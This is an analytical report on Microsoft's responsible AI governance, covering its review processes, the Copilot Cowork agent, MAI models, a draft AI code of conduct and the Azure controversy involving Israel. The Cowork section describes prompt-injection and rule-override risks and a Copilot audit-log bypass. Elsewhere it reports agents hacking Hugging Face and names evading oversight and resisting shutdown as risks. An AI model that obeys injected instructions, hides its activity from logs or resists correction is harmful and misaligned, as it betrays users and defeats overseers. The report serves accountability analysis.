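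The new version of the Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds, including custom systems for individual customers, and treats models, platforms and finished applications separately. The Deployer Chapter, which has no counterpart in earlier versions, covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft deploys for its own staff or for people outside the company.

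Developers follow two kinds of requirements. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, and the first is to "know" the technology by working out which of its features or uses need extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents or sensitive interactions. A team that builds an agent would follow the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. Microsoft can add a scenario for a new kind of product without rewriting the other requirements. Teams working on frontier models have the same obligations as in the Frontier Governance Framework.

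The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one of the new sets of scenario requirements, covers systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember users and adapt to them over time. Teams must use techniques that prevent the system from behaving like a person, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people get stronger protection. Such a policy would clearly have applied to Bing Chat's declaration of love to a journalist in 2023, roughly three years before the policy was introduced.

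Staff now answer a few factual questions about their product, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. This lets people without specialist knowledge start the process, but a wrong answer could place a risky product under lighter requirements than it needs. Microsoft says it has added quality controls for that reason. It wants automation because of the number of reviews. Staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review between July 2025 and June 2026.

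The Office's Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases in the same period, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Over 30% involved agents or similar autonomy. Microsoft gives no count of refusals or delays alongside these totals, so they don't show how often reviewers changed a product.

### Copilot Cowork

One of those reviews concerned Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365. A user describes a task in ordinary language, such as sending emails with attachments or arranging meetings, and Cowork carries it out. Microsoft says Cowork qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. None of the three triggers mentions agents, and the company does not specify which one Cowork met. Microsoft may be interpreting the triggers broadly, which would be sensible for a tool that can act in a user's name.

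The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified the main risks. Users might prompt Cowork to ignore its rules. Outsiders might hide instructions in a web page or document that Cowork reads, which is called cross-prompt injection. Cowork might also produce harmful content or get a task wrong.

The product team then wrote its own tests for these risks. Microsoft says the results "showed a higher degree of resistance" while performance held up. The company gives no test scores or baseline, so readers cannot tell how often hidden instructions succeed.

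Microsoft says Cowork can access only what the user can already access. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics, warns the user when it detects possible hidden instructions, and labels its output as AI-assisted. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request.

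That exception weakens the most important safeguard. Someone who tells Cowork to answer the day's emails has arguably approved every reply in advance, including any influenced by a malicious message. Limiting Cowork to the user's own access does not help much, since an employee's mailbox can hold plenty of confidential material. But asking for approval at every step would make the agent tedious to use, and users may stop reading the requests.

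Microsoft offered Cowork through a limited-release programme in late March 2026 and put it on general sale in June. The company says the interval let it find problems in real use, but it does not report any.

In a separate incident in the same report, as with Recall, people outside the company found the problem. External researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the Unified Audit Logs, the central record of activity in Microsoft 365. Customers who hand work to agents rely on such records to reconstruct what happened. A second set of logs had captured the activity, and Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault.

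### MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, works through a problem before answering. TechRadar reported that Suleyman announced it with six other models and said Microsoft had trained it on "clean and commercially licensed data". As a general-purpose model, it is a natural candidate for the Frontier Governance Framework.

Microsoft disclosed little in its transparency report about how it tested MAI-Thinking-1. The developers identified harmful content, risks from agents and misuse for cyberattacks as the key risks. A select group of customers received the model first, broader testing followed, and the public preview opened in August 2026. Microsoft promises in the framework to publish each model's risk classification and the relevant evaluations. The report includes neither for MAI-Thinking-1 and does not state whether the framework applied to it. Microsoft calls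 the model medium-sized, so it may have been too small to fall under the laws that define the framework's scope.

The same report gives far more detail on two image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. Testers first ran MAI-Image-1 without filters and confirmed that it could produce some harmful pictures. They then turned on filters for prompts and images and tried again with hostile prompts. In scenes such as people on a trampoline, the model sometimes added children nobody had asked for. The testers made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. For MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand and found what Microsoft describes as a very small number of potentially harmful ones.

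This is close to what Shane Jones asked of Copilot Designer two years earlier, when he complained that it produced content users had not requested. The case study has few figures, but an outsider can follow what the testers did and why they changed the filter. Microsoft could have written a similar account for MAI-Thinking-1, whose possible misuse for cyberattacks is at least as serious.

### The draft Code of Conduct

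On 14 September 2026 Suleyman's division published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of principles for training its models. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that he called the discussion urgent because in July about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

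Models must refuse requests to help anyone with weapons of mass destruction, produce violent or sexually explicit material, or launch cyberattacks, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. They must not try to evade human oversight, resist correction or shutdown, or hide their reasoning. Bishop (2026) also highlights these limits on the models' own conduct in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. A model should treat any breach of the Code as a failure, even if it completes its task.

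In the draft, Microsoft also states that its models are "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for them. BNN Bloomberg contrasts this with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude could develop sentience or moral status.

The rule against resisting shutdown addresses much the same risk as loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft knows how it wants a model to behave, but says it is still working out how to test before release whether a model would behave otherwise. Training a model on a principle does not guarantee that the model will follow it, so the Code cannot replace the missing threshold.

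The Code was not yet in use when Microsoft published the draft. Woollacott reported that the company asked for public comments over six weeks, which would have ended in late October, and planned to issue a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide model development from 2027. One open question was how a model should deal with a person in a sensitive state, a subject the Standard's Sensitive Interactions Policy already covers.

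It is unclear what part the Council or the Office of Responsible AI had in the draft, or which would prevail if the Code and the Standard conflicted. Responsibility for the Frontier Governance Framework is clearer, because Crampton has to review any update before Microsoft adopts it.

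## Outside checks on Microsoft's account, 2024 to 2026

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies, including Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House to develop AI safely, securely and transparently. Microsoft also promised an annual report on its responsible AI programme. It published the first on 1 May 2024, according to JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and has since published two more. These reports are the main public source of figures on Microsoft's reviews. Journalists, shareholders and outside testers have produced other evidence, some of it about problems that Microsoft's checks had missed.

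### What the transparency reports count

The reports describe two kinds of review. The Office of Responsible AI examines Sensitive Uses, and experts from across the company check generative AI products and features before release. The sections on reviews give these counts:

| Report | Sensitive Use reviews | Generative AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 900 since 2019, including 300 in 2023 | No count |
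| 2025 | No total; 77% of cases in 2024 involved generative AI | Over 1,300 in 2024 |
| 2026 | Over 1,900 since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |

The totals allow a rough estimate of growth. If the 900 cases Microsoft reported in 2024 cover the period through 2023, the Sensitive Uses team took on about 1,000 more by June 2026, including about 550 before July 2025. On that assumption, the annual rate rose from 300 in 2023 to about 370 over the next year and a half, and to 450 in the year to June 2026. Reviews of generative AI nearly doubled from the 2024 figure in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) to the latest figure. The two kinds of review may overlap, so adding them together could count some cases twice.

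The review sections of the first two reports and the 2026 report give no number of refusals, delays or changes, so the counts measure only workload. A team that approved all 450 cases unchanged would report the same figure as a team that stopped half of them. The count also rises when Microsoft builds more products or interprets its triggers more broadly, even if the reviewers have no more effect.

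The counts could also understate the programme's influence, because a team that drops an idea after checking Microsoft's restrictions on AI uses may never submit a case. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing on the OECD's website, the Office defines "restricted uses" in addition to sensitive ones and typically limits their development or deployment. Microsoft has added restrictions to cover practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring.

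The case studies show more clearly what reviewers ask for. One is about Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. To meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements, the developers left the feature off by default and kept each draft out of the patient's record until a radiologist had signed it off. In another, the team behind Copilot's voice feature added a check that blocks speech too different from the voices on offer, to prevent the system from mimicking a real person.

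These are substantial changes to products, but Microsoft chose the examples. Every case study in the three sections on reviews ends with a release, so readers learn how reviewers improve a product that Microsoft intends to ship but nothing about when they stop one.

Microsoft could publish the results of its Sensitive Uses reviews without naming confidential products, as it already does for problems that people report to its security response centre. The centre opened more than 600 AI safety or security cases in 2025, which Microsoft breaks down by type: 28% were not vulnerabilities, 21.3% involved the disclosure of information, and 13% involved harm from the AI itself. A similar table showing how many Sensitive Uses cases reviewers refused, restricted or approved unchanged would be more useful than the totals.

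### The Israeli military and Azure

The best-documented test of Microsoft's controls on its customers began outside the review process. Employees had been raising concerns about the company's work for the Israeli military since 2024, according to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice in support of a shareholder proposal. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid staged repeated protests.

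In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had increased nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Fortune wrote that May that the AP had found the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results with its own AI targeting systems.

Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. The lack of evidence was only weak reassurance because Microsoft, by its own account, could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or what happened in the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

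On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was using Azure to store a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, which Davies and Abraham (2025) called an "urgent" external inquiry in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. The law firm Covington & Burling led it, with technical help from a consulting firm.

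On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud and AI services, as Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) reported. The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft otherwise continued to supply the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

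After the press uncovered the use, Microsoft enforced its contract with the customer. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, cites the company's terms of service, Acceptable Use Policy and code of conduct for business customers' use of AI as the basis for the decision. These prohibit uses that facilitate the mass surveillance of civilians. The summary does not mention a Sensitive Use review, the Office of Responsible AI or the Council.

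The responsible AI reviews were poorly suited to finding it. They mostly examine what Microsoft builds, before it is released, whereas the ministry was using general storage and AI services under what the company calls a standard commercial relationship. When a California police department wanted facial recognition for its cameras, Microsoft's reviewers had a specific use to judge, but a customer that buys general cloud services can decide later how to use them.

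Customer privacy also limited what Microsoft could learn, but only partly explains the failure. Covington's team found its evidence in Microsoft's own business data, without opening the ministry's files. Microsoft probably held much of that data in May, when it reported finding nothing. The Guardian's report gave investigators a precise allegation to check. Microsoft might have noticed some of the signs earlier if it had routinely looked for unusual storage or AI use by military customers.

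The decision probably did not end the surveillance. Microsoft itself cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

Weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft fired four employees who had taken part in protests. The investors behind the 2026 filing argue that the dismissals appear retaliatory and may deter people from reporting harm. Protesting is different from filing a report, so the dismissals do not prove that Microsoft punishes people who use its official channels, but that distinction may not reassure a worried employee.

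That autumn Smith told staff about a new channel, "Trusted Technology Review", where they can report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how Microsoft's technology is developed or used. A dedicated group follows up on the reports. In 2024, Shane Jones had complained that the Office apparently had no such system.

In May 2026 several managers in the government division of Microsoft Israel had reportedly left, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. The local subsidiary's top executive also departed after an internal investigation. On 4 June Microsoft announced that the inquiry was complete. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026) quotes the Guardian's report on the new controls. Microsoft said it would:

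- improve its human rights checks before signing contracts related to national security;
- look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries;
- periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security as circumstances change;
- give employees more guidance on those policies and on when to escalate a question;
- provide more ways to raise concerns, including the new reporting channel.

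The first measure would help most in a case like this one, because Microsoft would examine a military customer before the sale. The inquiry reportedly examined whether employees in Israel felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military, and the second measure may be a response to that question. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) mentions the question and criticises Microsoft for leaving the managers' departures out of its summary.

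Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the factual findings. The summary confirms the broad result but omits how much data the ministry stored, how many subscriptions Microsoft disabled, and when the use began. Investor Advocates for Social Justice also complains that the company does not explain its method, which is slightly overstated because Microsoft does explain that investigators used business data, not customer content. The group is right that the follow-up steps have no deadlines.

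### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders have pressed for more disclosure from Microsoft's board, which has a committee that oversees the responsible AI programme. Six outside proposals went to a vote at the 2024 annual meeting, and none passed. Three concerned the risks of AI to Microsoft's business, and two others the effect of its technology on human rights and its role in military applications. GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business* reported that the board opposed all six, citing existing programmes and safeguards in each area.

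The board again opposed all six outside proposals at the meeting on 5 December 2025, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders invoke Orwell and Copilot as execs tout generational moment*. Five of them concerned AI, data or human rights:

| Proposal in 2025 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Report on data operations in human rights hotspots | Over 27% |
| Report on whether human rights due diligence prevents, finds and addresses misuse by customers | 26.34% |
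| Report on oversight of AI data usage | 13.36% |
| Audit of censorship risks in Microsoft's European Security Program | 0.79% |
| Report on risks of censorship in generative AI | 0.69% |

The last three figures come from Microsoft's official results. PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* records the 26.34%, and the figure for data operations comes from that proposal's supporters. Human rights drew about twice as much support as AI data, and the controversy over the Israeli military probably helped. GeekWire noted that the two human rights proposals followed a summer of criticism and protests.

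The due diligence proposal had at least 60 co-signers, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). Opponents considered it a campaign against Israel. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025) welcomed its defeat and said the proposal called for conflict-specific due diligence targeting Israel. The proposal's request covers misuse by any customer and names no country, although its supporters used Israel as their main example.

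Shareholders will vote on the same request again on 8 December 2026. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, filed it with 55 other shareholders. Together they hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, compared with about $80 million for the previous year's filers.

In the new proposal, published by IPJC (2026), the filers argue that Microsoft's due diligence is ineffective because The Guardian, not Microsoft, identified the misuse. The sequence of events supports their claim about who identified it. But they also write that Microsoft confirmed that its cloud stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians, which overstates what Microsoft said. The company reported evidence for "elements" of The Guardian's story, and nobody in its investigation looked at the files.

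The filers also cite the use of Microsoft's cloud by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Microsoft says it does not believe ICE uses its services for mass surveillance. Employees have filed internal ethics reports about this. Microsoft may be right, but its May 2025 assurance about Israel lasted only four months, so investors have good reason to ask how it checks.

Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals for votes like these through 2027, even as the US Securities and Exchange Commission moves to end federal oversight of such votes.

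### Outside tests and certification

Microsoft has also invited outsiders to test its products. For the first transparency report, NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, tested Microsoft Designer, the image tool that Jones had complained about. NewsGuard tried to get the tool to illustrate prominent false stories about politics, elections and international affairs.

NewsGuard's prompts produced 275 images, 12% of which contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved its safeguards, reran prompts from the test, and found problematic content in 3.6% of the new images.

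The size of the improvement is unclear. Microsoft writes that it repeated the prompts that had caused problems, but does not say how many images the second test included. If the 3.6% refers only to those prompts, the changes fixed nearly all of them. If it refers to a full set of 275, about ten bad images remained, roughly a third of the original number. Microsoft also ran the second test itself, with prompts it already knew, so the result does not show how the tool would handle new ones.

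External testing has since expanded. In 2024 Microsoft said it was building up outside red-teaming capacity for highly capable models, in line with its White House commitments. In the year to mid-2026 it worked with ten firms specialising in general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute that allow for outside evaluations. This is good evidence that Microsoft has followed through on external testing. However, its descriptions of these arrangements include no results, so readers cannot tell whether the testers found serious problems or whether Microsoft changed a release because of them.

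Microsoft's most formal outside endorsement is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems. Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version were certified in early 2025. Microsoft says in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that it is one of the few companies certified across a broad portfolio, which now includes Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant.

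An independent auditor grants the certificate after checking that a company has a structured way of managing the risks of developing, deploying and running AI. This is stronger evidence than the company's own description of its process. But the standard covers the management system and sets no minimum level of safety for products. A company could identify a risk, document its decision to accept a level of harm that others would consider too high, and still meet the standard. Microsoft also says it was a key contributor to the standard, so it helped shape the criteria that auditors now apply to it.
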